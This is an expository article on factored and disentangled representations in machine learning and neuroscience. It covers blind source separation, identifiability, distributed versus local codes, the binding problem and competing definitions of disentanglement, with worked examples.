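# Factored and disentangled representations: distributed codes, blind source separation and the recovery of underlying causes

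## Hidden causes, observed data and codes

A disentangled representation describes data in a way that keeps the data's causes separate. Most recordings, images and texts have several causes. A photograph depends on which objects are in view, where they are and how the light falls, and nearly every pixel depends on all of these. A program that receives only the pixels has to infer these causes from them to describe the objects and the light separately. Researchers in statistics, signal processing, neuroscience and machine learning study when this is possible and how to tell whether it has worked.

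### Two examples

Suppose that two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on how far it stands from each speaker. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe this situation with two equations, leaving out echoes and delays. Write z₁ and z₂ for the sound amplitudes of the two voices at one instant, and x₁ and x₂ for what the microphones record:

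x₁ = a₁₁z₁ + a₁₂z₂

x₂ = a₂₁z₁ + a₂₂z₂

The four weights a represent the effect of the distances. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, the two microphones record x₁ = 2z₁ + 3z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ + z₂. Anyone who knows these weights can recover the voices with simple algebra, since x₁ − x₂ = 2z₂. In practice nobody knows the weights, so we have to estimate both the weights and the voices from the recordings alone, which is called the cocktail party problem.

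The other example is a collection of pictures, each showing one shape on a plain background. The shape's colour, size and position vary from picture to picture. Researchers use collections like this because they generate the pictures themselves and so know the true causes of each one. *dSprites* (2017), by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, contains 737,280 pictures of a white square, ellipse or heart that differ in scale, rotation and position. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) describes a variant that gives each shape a randomly chosen colour, which is close to the example here. *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), by Burgess and Kim, contains 480,000 pictures of solid objects in which the colours of the floor, wall and object vary.

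The pictures are harder to separate into their causes than the sound. A recording is a weighted sum of voices, but a picture is not a weighted sum of a colour, a size and a position. For example, averaging a picture of a shape on the left with a picture of the same shape on the right, pixel by pixel, gives two faint shapes, one on each side, instead of one shape at the average position in the middle.

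### Factors, mixing function and code

One notation covers both examples. The quantities that produce an observation are its *factors of variation*, or factors for short, and the letter z stands for the whole list of them: two amplitudes in the case of the voices; colour, size and position in the case of the pictures. Statisticians call such quantities *latent variables*, meaning variables that nobody observes directly and that have to be inferred from their effects. The letter x stands for the observed data. An unknown function g, the *mixing function*, turns factors into data:

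x = g(z)

For the voices, g is the pair of equations above. For the pictures, g is the drawing program, which turns a handful of numbers into thousands (a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers). Recovery is possible only if different factors always give different data. If the shape had the same colour as the background, for example, no method could find its position.

An *encoder* is a function f that works in the opposite direction, taking an observation x and returning a list of numbers f(x), called the *code* or representation. The function is usually learned from examples. A network built for another purpose can also contain an encoder. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the example of the first ten layers of an image classifier, which map a picture to a list of activation values that the remaining layers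 use.

Each number in the code is one *coordinate*. If the code is the activity of a neural network, each coordinate is the activity of one *unit*, or artificial neuron. A code with m coordinates is also a point in a space with m axes. A factor need not lie along one axis. It may occupy a *subspace*, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat piece of the space. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an object that moves around a grid and changes colour. The colour subspace could have one dimension for hue, or three for red, green and blue. Under the paper's definition, a change of colour must move the code only within the colour subspace. Other definitions require one coordinate per factor.

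Whether the neuron axes are worth studying depends on the part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In the hidden layers of its multilayer perceptron blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes different from all other directions, so a single neuron is at least a reasonable candidate for carrying a single factor. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. No operation there singles out the neuron axes, so a factor may just as well lie along a direction that involves many neurons.

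### Independence and zero correlation

Many recovery results assume that the factors are statistically independent. In plain words, knowing one factor gives no information about the other. The exact condition is that their joint probability is a product:

p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁) p(z₂)

The dSprites pictures satisfy this by construction, because the collection contains every combination of factor values exactly once. A third of the pictures show a heart, and a sixth have the smallest of the six scales. Hearts at the smallest scale make up exactly 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 of the collection, and the same multiplication works for every other pair of values of different factors.

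Mixing usually destroys independence. Suppose the two voices are independent, each with an amplitude uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, and are mixed with the weights 2, 3, 2 and 1 from above. The largest value x₁ can take is 5√3, about 8.7. This happens only when both voices are at their maximum, so x₂ must then be 3√3, about 5.2. The value recorded by the first microphone can therefore determine the value recorded by the second, even though the voices are independent.

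Independence is easy to confuse with zero correlation, which is a much weaker condition. Two variables are uncorrelated when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. This rules out a straight-line trend between them and leaves every other kind of relation open. Hyvärinen and Oja show the gap with a pair (y₁, y₂) that takes one of four values, each with probability 1/4:

(0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0)

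Both variables average zero, and their product is always zero because one of them is always zero, so their correlation is zero. The variables still depend on each other, since y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is 1. Each variable is 0 with probability 1/2, so by the product rule for independent variables the pair (0, 0) would occur a quarter of the time, but it never does. The dependence also appears in the squares. If the variables were independent, the average of y₁²y₂² would equal the average of y₁² times the average of y₂², which is 1/4, but the average of y₁²y₂² is 0.

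These four points can themselves be produced by mixing two independent sources. If u and v are independent fair coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, and y₁ = (u + v)/2 and y₂ = (u − v)/2, then the four outcomes of the tosses give exactly the four points. Because y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated, someone who checked only correlations might mistake them for the original sources.

The factors in real data are often dependent. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit. Room temperature and current may vary independently, but a thermostat that switches the current according to the temperature makes them correlated. Each can still vary when the other is held fixed, so it still makes sense to treat them as separate factors. Voltage is not a separate factor in this sense, because current and resistance together determine it completely.

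### What it means to identify the factors

An encoder cannot, in general, recover the factors exactly. If the first voice were twice as loud and both microphones were half as sensitive to it, the recording x₁ = 2z₁ + 3z₂ would become 1 × (2z₁) + 3z₂, which is the same recording. Swapping the labels "first voice" and "second voice", along with their weights, also leaves the recordings unchanged. Any useful definition of success must therefore allow for such differences and specify which ones are allowed.

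Joshi and colleagues state the definition as follows. Write f∘g for the function that first applies g and then f; it leads from the true factors, through the data, to the code. Let 𝒢 be a class of transformations that one is willing to accept. The encoder f *identifies* the factors up to 𝒢 if

f∘g = h for some h in 𝒢.

What this definition requires depends on the choice of 𝒢. If 𝒢 contained every invertible function, any encoder that lost no information would satisfy it, including one that returned the two microphone recordings unchanged. The basic definition assumes that the code has as many coordinates as there are factors. For a larger code, Joshi and colleagues require only that some selection of its coordinates meet the condition.

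The definition concerns one encoder, and checking it requires the true factors. Theorems about *identifiability* address a broader question, whether the data and the assumptions together leave room for a different answer. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with coins. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, enough tosses determine θ. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is zero or more. The share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same share as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and a million more tosses would not distinguish them. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that this is a fault of the model, which no better estimation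 method can fix.

The same reasoning applies to factors. Suppose a rival account, with other factors z′ and another mixing function g′, produces data with the same probabilities as the true account. An encoder f that inverts g′ will fit the data perfectly but return z′ instead of z. The function h = f∘g then maps the true factors to the rival ones. Under the assumptions of an identifiability theorem, every such h belongs to the class 𝒢, whose members are the *permitted ambiguity* of the result.

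### Three classes of permitted ambiguity

Most results fall into three classes. In one example, pictures vary in only two factors, the width w of the shape and its horizontal position p, measured from the centre.

A code that *reorders and rescales* contains each factor once, in any order, multiplied by any nonzero number. It has the form h(z) = PDz, where the matrix D multiplies each factor by its own number and the matrix P sets the order. For example, the code (−p, 10w) puts position first, measured from right to left, and converts width from centimetres to millimetres.

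A code can also *stretch each factor separately*. Each coordinate is still a function of a single factor, but the function may be curved, as long as it is smooth and invertible. The order may also change. For example, the code (w², tanh p) replaces the width w of a square with its area and squeezes positions p together towards the edges of the picture.

*Any invertible linear mix* has the form h(z) = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. The code (w + p, w − p) is an example. It loses no information, since half the sum of its coordinates is w and half their difference is p, but each coordinate depends on both width and position.

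The difference shows when the shape moves and its width stays the same:

| Permitted ambiguity | Example code | Code at w = 3, p = 1 | Code at w = 3, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder and rescale | (−p, 10w) | (−1, 30) | (−2, 30) |
| Stretch each factor separately | (w², tanh p) | (9, 0.76) | (9, 0.96) |
| Any invertible linear mix | (w + p, w − p) | (4, 2) | (5, 1) |

In the first two rows, one number changes and the other stays the same. In the last row both change, although only one thing happened in the picture.

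Reordering and rescaling is a special case of both other classes, so a theorem that guarantees recovery up to this class is the strongest of the three kinds. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that a smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions. The names of the classes vary across the literature. Mueller and colleagues also define a class "up to elementwise nonlinearities", but theirs allows a matrix to mix the factors after the stretching, which makes it much wider than the stretch class here.

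None of these classes depends on whether the factors are independent. If wide shapes mostly appeared on the right, the two coordinates of (−p, 10w) would be correlated, but the code would still give each factor its own coordinate.

The class determines whether single neurons are worth reading when interpreting a network's internal activity. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) explains that an arbitrary linear mix almost certainly leaves each neuron responding to a combination of factors, whereas reordering and rescaling leaves each neuron responding to one. The class also matters for changing the network's behaviour, because under a linear mix even the neuron that best tracks one factor may carry others, and adjusting it may change those too.

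## Why distributed codes make factoring possible

An encoder can represent factors separately only if its code has separate parts for them, and the simplest kind of code has none. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a scheme with one computing element for each entity a *local* representation. A local code for the pictures of shapes would have one unit for a small red heart on the left and another for a small red heart on the right, and nothing in the code would show that the two pictures are alike. In a *distributed* code, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many entities.

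Whether a code is local depends on what counts as an entity. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton defines "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two sets, such as concepts and neurons. A unit that responds to everything red is a local code for redness, but it is also part of a distributed code for red hearts.

### Counting units and parameters

Suppose the pictures vary in five factors (shape, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position) and each factor has ten possible values. That makes 10⁵ = 100,000 different pictures, and a local code needs a unit for each. A *grouped* code has ten units per factor, one for each value, so it needs only 50 units, and every picture activates five of them. More generally, n features with k values each can describe kⁿ concepts (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016, *Deep Learning*, chapter *Representation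 Learning*).

A more compact code than the grouped one gives each picture its own randomly chosen string of zeros and ones. This takes 17 units, because 16 units allow only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different strings, while 17 allow 2¹⁷ = 131,072. This code is also distributed, since each picture is a pattern over all 17 units and each unit is on for about half of the pictures.

| Code | Units | Active units per picture | Free parameters of an additive readout |
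|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Grouped by factor | 50 | 5 | 46 |
| Arbitrary binary | 17 | about half | 18 |

A *readout* is a later stage that computes something from the code. An additive readout gives each unit a weight and adds up the weights of the active units. (For the binary code it also needs a constant, which is the eighteenth parameter.) On a local code, this is a lookup table with one free entry per picture. On the grouped code there are 50 weights, but some changes to them have no effect. For example, adding 1 to all ten colour weights and subtracting 1 from all ten shape weights leaves every sum the same, because each picture has exactly one colour and one shape. There are four independent adjustments of this kind, so 46 free parameters remain: one baseline, plus nine differences for each of the five factors.

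If the quantity to predict is a sum of one contribution per factor, 46 pictures are enough to learn it: any starting picture and the 45 that differ from it in a single factor. These determine the right answer for the other 99,954, whereas a lookup table needs the answer for every picture. The grouped code also confines all the pictures to a flat region of 45 dimensions, and researchers have looked for such low dimension counts in transformers.

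### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Hinton and colleagues argue that distributed codes generalise automatically. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. In a network with a distributed code, storing this fact about chimpanzees changes the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of these units, so its effects change in a similar way. With a local code, only the connections of the chimpanzee unit change, so generalising requires an extra mechanism, such as activity spreading from each unit to the units for similar concepts.

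If we then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, liking onions looks like a quirk of chimpanzees, and the estimate for gorillas should fall. Hinton and colleagues explain that a network will draw this conclusion if its units divide into two subgroups. All apes share the same pattern in one subgroup, which represents the *type*. The other subgroup represents the features that distinguish each *instance*. A new fact about chimpanzees is initially linked to both subpatterns, and later facts about other apes shift the link towards one or the other.

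In a small example, each kind of ape activates four units, two that all apes share and two of its own. An additive readout starts with weights of zero and corrects each error by changing all the active weights equally. Once it has learned to give chimpanzees a score of 1 for liking onions, each of their four weights is 1/4. Gorillas share two of those units, so they score 1/2. If the readout also learns a score of 0 for gibbons and orangutans, training until it fits all three facts, the score for gorillas falls to 1/4. If gibbons and orangutans like onions as well, it rises to 3/4.

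The type and instance subgroups are already a simple factored code. They can nest, because most types are instances of a more general type, and they can overlap, because an animal can be both an ape and a pet.

### From shared units to unseen combinations

The general argument for such codes rests on an assumption listed in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), that several underlying factors generate the data. If these factors combine freely, most combinations will be new to the learner. A training set of 1,000 pictures covers at most 1% of the 100,000 in the example. Some domains lack this structure. Hinton and colleagues point out that the meanings of short words are close to arbitrary, so knowing what some strings of letters mean does not help to predict what a new string means.

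In a distributed code, units stand for parts or properties, so a new combination is a new pattern over existing units. A local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections for each new combination, and there may be none. Hinton and colleagues consider a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The chance that at least one of them connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million.

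The remaining premise is that what one learns about a factor stays true when the other factors change. Bengio and colleagues assume that this mostly holds. Where it does, a decoder can work on combinations of factors it was not trained on. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences* illustrates this with red and blue triangles and circles. If these four stimuli lie at the corners of a square in the space of neural activity, with shape varying along one side and colour along the other, a linear decoder trained to tell red triangles from red circles also separates blue triangles from blue circles.

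A code with reusable units can always represent an unseen combination of factors, but the readout will give the correct target for that combination only if the target depends on the factors in a suitable way.

### Coarse coding

The factors so far have each had ten separate values. For continuous factors such as position, Hinton and colleagues found a less obvious benefit of distributed codes. They consider on/off units that represent the position of a dot in a plane. The *accuracy* of a code is the number of different patterns that occur as the dot moves a standard distance. A local code divides the plane into small separate zones with one unit each, so 10,000 units give a 100 by 100 grid, and the accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. In k dimensions, it grows with the kth root.

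*Coarse coding* gives each unit a large circular zone instead. The zones overlap, and their centres lie scattered at random. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a dot moving along a straight line crosses every zone whose centre lies within one radius r of the line. In the plane these centres fill a strip whose width is proportional to r. In k dimensions they fill a cylinder whose cross-section is proportional to rᵏ⁻¹. With n units, the accuracy a is therefore

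a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

Doubling the radius of the zones in a six-dimensional space, such as the space of possible edge segments in three dimensions, multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. The combination of active units becomes much more specific even though each unit becomes less so. The exponent is one less than the number of dimensions, so in one dimension the size of the zones does not affect accuracy.

When zones are large, several dots can fall into the same ones, and the pattern then no longer shows where each dot is. So Hinton and colleagues advise making zones about as wide as the usual distance between dots that are present together. Large zones also give nearby positions similar patterns, so an additive readout will respond to them similarly. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours.

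A coarse code is distributed but not factored, because whether a dot lies in a round zone depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together. Both this code and one with a separate group of units for each coordinate have an accuracy proportional to n, so efficiency alone is no clear reason to represent the two coordinates separately.

### How many regions n features can distinguish

Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about the features a network learns. Clustering and similar methods assign each region of the input space its own prototype, so they need on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions. Features that can be active together may distinguish exponentially many regions.

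The exact number is known for simple features that switch on when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, the boundary of each feature is a straight line. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, give the number of regions that m lines in general position create:

m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1

The formula follows from adding the lines one at a time. A new line crosses the m existing lines at m points, so it passes through m + 1 regions and cuts each in two. Three lines give 7 regions, so one of the 2³ = 8 on-off patterns never occurs. Twenty lines give 211 regions with only 60 parameters, because each line has two weights and a threshold.

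For n features and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose j" for j from 0 to d. Twenty features of ten inputs have 220 parameters and can divide the input space into up to 616,666 regions.

A simple readout cannot label all these regions independently, which Goodfellow and colleagues regard as part of the advantage. A classifier that detects people does not need to treat a woman with glasses differently from a man without glasses, and a readout that can express fewer functions needs fewer examples to learn a good one. However, the number of regions does not depend on whether the boundaries follow true factors. Any twenty lines in general position make 211 regions.

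### Distributed codes that are not factored

The arbitrary 17-bit code gives every picture its own pattern, so it loses no information, but it does not preserve the similarity between pictures. Two pictures that differ only in colour agree on about half of their bits, and so do two pictures that differ in everything. In the grouped code, the first pair would share four active units and the second pair none. Under the arbitrary code, a fact about red hearts therefore carries over to blue hearts no better than to any other picture. Even colour is hard to read, because almost certainly no setting of the 18 parameters separates the 10,000 red pictures from the rest.

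Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, objected to the random patterns that were common in research at the time. He gave the example of a network that stores facts about families as triples of a person, a relationship and another person. If one unit is active for all old people, the network can learn once that husbands and wives are of similar age, and can then guess that the husband of a newcomer called Jane is old because Jane is. If Jane's pattern is random, no unit marks her as old, so the network can't apply the rule to her. Hinton concluded that good units divide the items into sets that help to express the regularities of the domain.

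The 50 activities in the grouped code form a point in a 50-dimensional space, and a random rotation of that space gives a new code in which each unit responds to a blend of all five factors. Rotation preserves the inner product of two codes, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In the grouped code, this is the number of factor values that two pictures share. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, use the fact that a linear readout trained by gradient descent from zero weights depends on the code only through these inner products. Such a readout will therefore generalise from the rotated code exactly as it does from the original.

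Individual units in the rotated code are no longer meaningful on their own, just as in an arbitrary linear mix of factors. A training method that favours readouts with few nonzero weights also loses its advantage, since a rule that needed only the unit for red now needs nearly all 50 units. The rotated code is not factored if each factor must have its own units, but it is if separate subspaces are enough, because the directions for each factor remain at right angles to those for the others.

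Neuroscientists have found cells that resemble the units of the rotated code. They call a cell *linearly mixed* when its activity is a weighted sum of several variables. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal that such cells help animals generalise across conditions.

A distributed code thus makes factoring possible but does not produce it. Hinton and colleagues described choosing the patterns as a difficult, unsolved problem, and Bengio and colleagues treat disentangling as a goal beyond having a distributed code. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) illustrates the difference in monkeys learning a task in which one pair of colours signalled the context in one set of stimuli and a different pair did so in another. Early in training, the animals' neurons carried information about context,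 but not in a form that the two sets shared. The cells that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other (a correlation of −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a linear decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

### Targets that depend on combinations

An additive readout of a grouped code fails when the effect of one factor depends on another. The smallest example is *exclusive-or*, where the target is 1 if exactly one of two properties is present and 0 otherwise. Write the readout as f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), with a and b equal to 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Whatever u and v are,

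f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

because each side contains u(0), u(1), v(0) and v(1) once. Exclusive-or would need 0 on the left and 2 on the right.

One remedy is to add units for combinations. Hinton and colleagues use a tiny language whose strings are w or l, then i or e, then g or f, and whose only words are "wig" and "leg". No set of weights on the single letters can separate the words from the other strings. Adding one unit for "wi" and one for "le" to the existing unit for f solves the problem, and no unit has to stand for a whole word.

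Another option is to keep the code and use a more powerful readout. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the rewarded direction is the exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder cannot recover this direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but a nonlinear decoder can, because the factored code contains all the information needed.

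Neither remedy guarantees correct answers for new combinations. For codes whose inner products depend only on how many components two items share, Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that a trained linear readout of two components has the form

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

on the pairs it has seen. The last term allows it to memorise any training data. For an unseen pair the last term is missing, and the prediction is again just a sum of two contributions. Some interactions do carry over when there are three components. If a context determines which of two features matters, the readout can learn what each feature means in each context and apply this to new pairs of features.

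Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that units for combinations can do harm where nobody needs them. In one task, the learner has to add the hidden values of two items. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of p chosen items, and the values average zero both among those items and overall. Let S be the share of the code that represents each item separately, which is 1/2 if there are no units for pairs. The predictions for new pairs are then the correct sums multiplied by

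m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the readout gives every new sum at two thirds of its true size, because it has stored part of each training answer in the units for pairs. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that added values associated with images showed the same shrinkage. The theorem covers only linear readouts of a fixed code, and other ways of learning may not have the same limits.

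These results weaken the claim that a factored code is enough for generalisation. Mixing factors can also be useful. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that cells which respond to combinations of factors may help the brain transmit information reliably through noisy neurons.

### Which property belongs to which object

A grouped code also doesn't record which features belong to the same object when there are several objects. A red square and a blue circle activate the units for red, blue, square and circle, and so do a blue square and a red circle. This is the *binding problem*, and it gets worse as factors are added. Two shapes that differ in all five factors activate ten units, and 16 different pairs of shapes would activate the same ten.

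A local code avoids the confusion because each combination has its own unit, but it gives up the sharing that made generalisation possible. Models that answer questions about images often mix up the properties of different objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) takes these errors as evidence that the models reuse codes for properties, since they would not make them if every combination had its own code. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model might also make mistakes when it sees small objects poorly. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a search task in which a model must find, for example, a green T among other coloured shapes. The model's attention went mainly to shapes that shared a feature with the target, as we would expect if their codes overlap.

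Several solutions keep the properties separate and add information about what belongs together. Hinton and colleagues represent "chimpanzees like onions" with one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked, using a distributed code inside each group. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* suggests processing objects one at a time, as people do. Location can also indicate which features belong together, because most surfaces are opaque and a viewer sees only one thing at each place. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models bind features using a spatial index that does not depend on what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. The solution remains incomplete in practice. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites several studies in which models became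 noticeably less accurate when objects were crowded or shared features.

### The case for local codes

Some psychologists reject the view that distributed codes should replace local ones. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) calls a model *localist* for a type of entity, such as words or faces, if every familiar example has at least one unit that responds more strongly to it than to anything else. Such a model may contain distributed codes elsewhere. By this definition, the grouped code is localist for colours and shapes, but not for whole pictures.

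Page disputes evidence that the brain's code for faces is distributed. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and found that the number of faces one could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They took this as evidence of a distributed code, but Page replies that local units can also respond in degrees. A unit representing his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it would help distinguish those two even though it represents neither. He simulated a localist network on 110 faces and reproduced the pattern.

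The same graded responses let localist models generalise, contrary to the criticism that they are only lookup tables. But an unfamiliar face has no unit of its own, so the network has to represent it with a distributed pattern of partial responses across the units for similar faces. The pattern's usefulness depends on the input code making the right faces similar.

Local codes have their clearest advantage where there is nothing to generalise, as with faces and names. Networks that store such pairs in distributed codes are prone to *catastrophic interference*, in which learning new pairs quickly overwrites old ones. Hinton and colleagues showed that distributed codes can at least represent arbitrary pairs. In their scheme, each intermediate unit responds to a set of w words and passes activity to every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. Each word activates u such units, and an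 element of meaning becomes active only if all u support it. If each element occurs in a fraction p of meanings, the chance that a wrong one becomes active is

(1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With p = 0.01, w = 20 and u = 10, this is about 2.5 in 100 million, and the network has half as many intermediate units as words. The calculation shows that the code has room for the pairs, but it does not show how to add new pairs without damaging the old ones.

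Networks sometimes learn local codes without being explicitly trained to. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, report that their earlier networks developed units for single letters and words when they had to hold several words in memory at once, and developed more of them as the number of words rose. This may be because a blend of several distributed patterns can be impossible to separate. When they trained networks on random input-output pairs alone, under 36 combinations of conditions and ten times each, they found no local units. Networks trained on photographs of faces did learn some, but only when several photographs had to produce the same output.

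## What counts as a factor and as a disentangled code

In the examples so far, someone supplied the list of factors. Whoever wrote the drawing program chose colour, size and position. Photographs and weather records come with no such list, so researchers must decide what counts as a factor before they can tell whether a code separates the factors. They have not agreed on a definition. Some definitions require independent units, and others require one coordinate for each factor. Still others start from the transformations that are possible in the world, or from the way each factor acts on the data.

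### Statistically independent units

Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for codes whose units are statistically independent, because such codes would help an animal learn whether an event predicts food. To do so, the animal must know how often the event happens anyway. If the units are independent, it can calculate that frequency for any combination of them by multiplying their individual probabilities, without having to count how often the combination occurs.

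Their method uses *entropy*, a measure H of how uncertain a quantity is. The entropies of the separate units always add up to at least the entropy of the whole code:

H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) ≥ H(y₁, …, yₙ)

The two sides are equal only if the units are independent. For codes that lose no information, the right side depends only on the data, so the code with the smallest sum on the left comes closest to independence.

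Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, trained neural networks to find such codes. In a binary *factorial code*, every unit is 0 or 1, the code determines the input, and each unit is independent of all the others. Schmidhuber gave each unit a predictor, a small network that receives the activities of the other units and outputs a guess Pᵢ at the unit's own activity yᵢ. In the version he preferred, the predictors are trained to minimise the total error

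V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the units are trained to maximise it, where the sum runs over all units and training inputs. A unit that copies another is perfectly predictable and adds nothing to V, so training pushes it towards something the other units leave out. The predictors need to be nonlinear. If a third unit is the exclusive-or of the first two, a linear predictor can't detect the redundancy. Schmidhuber conjectured that a factorial code maximises V whenever one exists, but he could justify this only in special cases.

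A factorial code may fail to match the true factors even when those factors are independent. Suppose that red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles are equally common, and that one unit is active for everything red and another for red squares and blue circles. Each unit is active half the time, both are active together a quarter of the time, and the pair determines the picture, so the code is factorial. But the second unit changes whenever the colour or the shape alone changes.

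In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that he had overestimated the importance of compression. Human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the brain does not seem to be economising on neurons. He now thought a good code should make hidden regularities explicit instead of removing them.

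### One coordinate per factor

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) traces one of the most widely cited definitions of disentanglement to *Representation Learning*. Under this definition, changing one coordinate of the code corresponds to changing one factor while the others stay fixed. The original text is less strict, since it allows that some factors, such as an object's position in space, need a group of numbers, and it expects simple dependencies between factors. *Representation Learning* also distinguishes disentangling from *invariance*, which discards the factors a task does not need. A disentangled code keeps as many factors as possible because nobody knows in advance which ones later tasks will need.

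Other researchers reverse the definition. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) holds that a change in one factor should change only a few coordinates. The strict version allows only one. For pictures that vary in width w and position p, the code (w, w², p) satisfies the first definition but not the strict version of the second, because changing the width changes two coordinates. The two definitions agree if the code has as many coordinates as there are factors and loses no information.

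Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three requirements. A code is *modular* if each coordinate carries information about at most one factor, *compact* if each factor occupies only one or a few coordinates, and *explicit* if a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers the factors from the code. For factors w and p, the code (w, w², p) is modular and explicit but less compact than (w, p), while (w + p, w − p) is explicit but not modular.

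Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition, because some factors are naturally represented by more than one number. They also point out that requiring a compact code leaves a network few acceptable solutions, so training is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

Modularity causes trouble when factors are dependent. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. A coordinate that represents the shape of a banana also reveals that the colour is probably yellow, so it carries information about two factors, however good the encoder is. If modularity means carrying no information at all about other factors, a coordinate can't be both modular and fully informative about its own factor. Their solution is to compare only cases in which the coordinate's own factor has the same value:

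I(Zⱼ; other factors | Yᵢ) = 0

Here Yᵢ is the factor, Zⱼ is its coordinate, and I measures how much information two quantities share once the quantity after the bar is known. The shape coordinate meets this condition if, among bananas, it gives no further information about colour. Almudévar and Ortega revise compactness in the same way, so that once Zⱼ is known, the rest of the code should add no information about Yᵢ. They also require that Zⱼ be unaffected by irrelevant influences such as the background, and that the whole code keep all the information the data contain about the factor.

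### One subspace for each group of transformations

Higgins and colleagues start from the ways an object can change. In their grid world, an object can move sideways, move up or down, or change colour without becoming a different object. These transformations form a *group*, which means that one can combine and undo them. The group is a *direct product* of three subgroups, since every transformation consists of one sideways move, one vertical move and one colour change, and their order does not matter.

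A code f is disentangled with respect to such a product if two conditions hold. First, for every transformation g and every state w of the world, there must be a matching change to the code:

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

On the left, the world changes and the encoder then encodes the result. On the right, the encoder encodes the original world and the matching change then acts on the code. Second, the code space must divide into subspaces, each of which changes only under its own subgroup. In the *linear* version of the definition, every change to the code must be a multiplication by a matrix.

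*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes this definition as using a product of groups where the first used a product of distributions. The definition doesn't depend on how often each transformation happens, so correlated factors aren't a problem for it.

Some factors that look separate fail this test. If you turn a book 90° about one axis and then about another, it ends up facing a different way than if you make the turns in the opposite order. Rotations in three dimensions are therefore not a direct product of rotations about each axis, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that a code should represent three-dimensional orientation in a single subspace.

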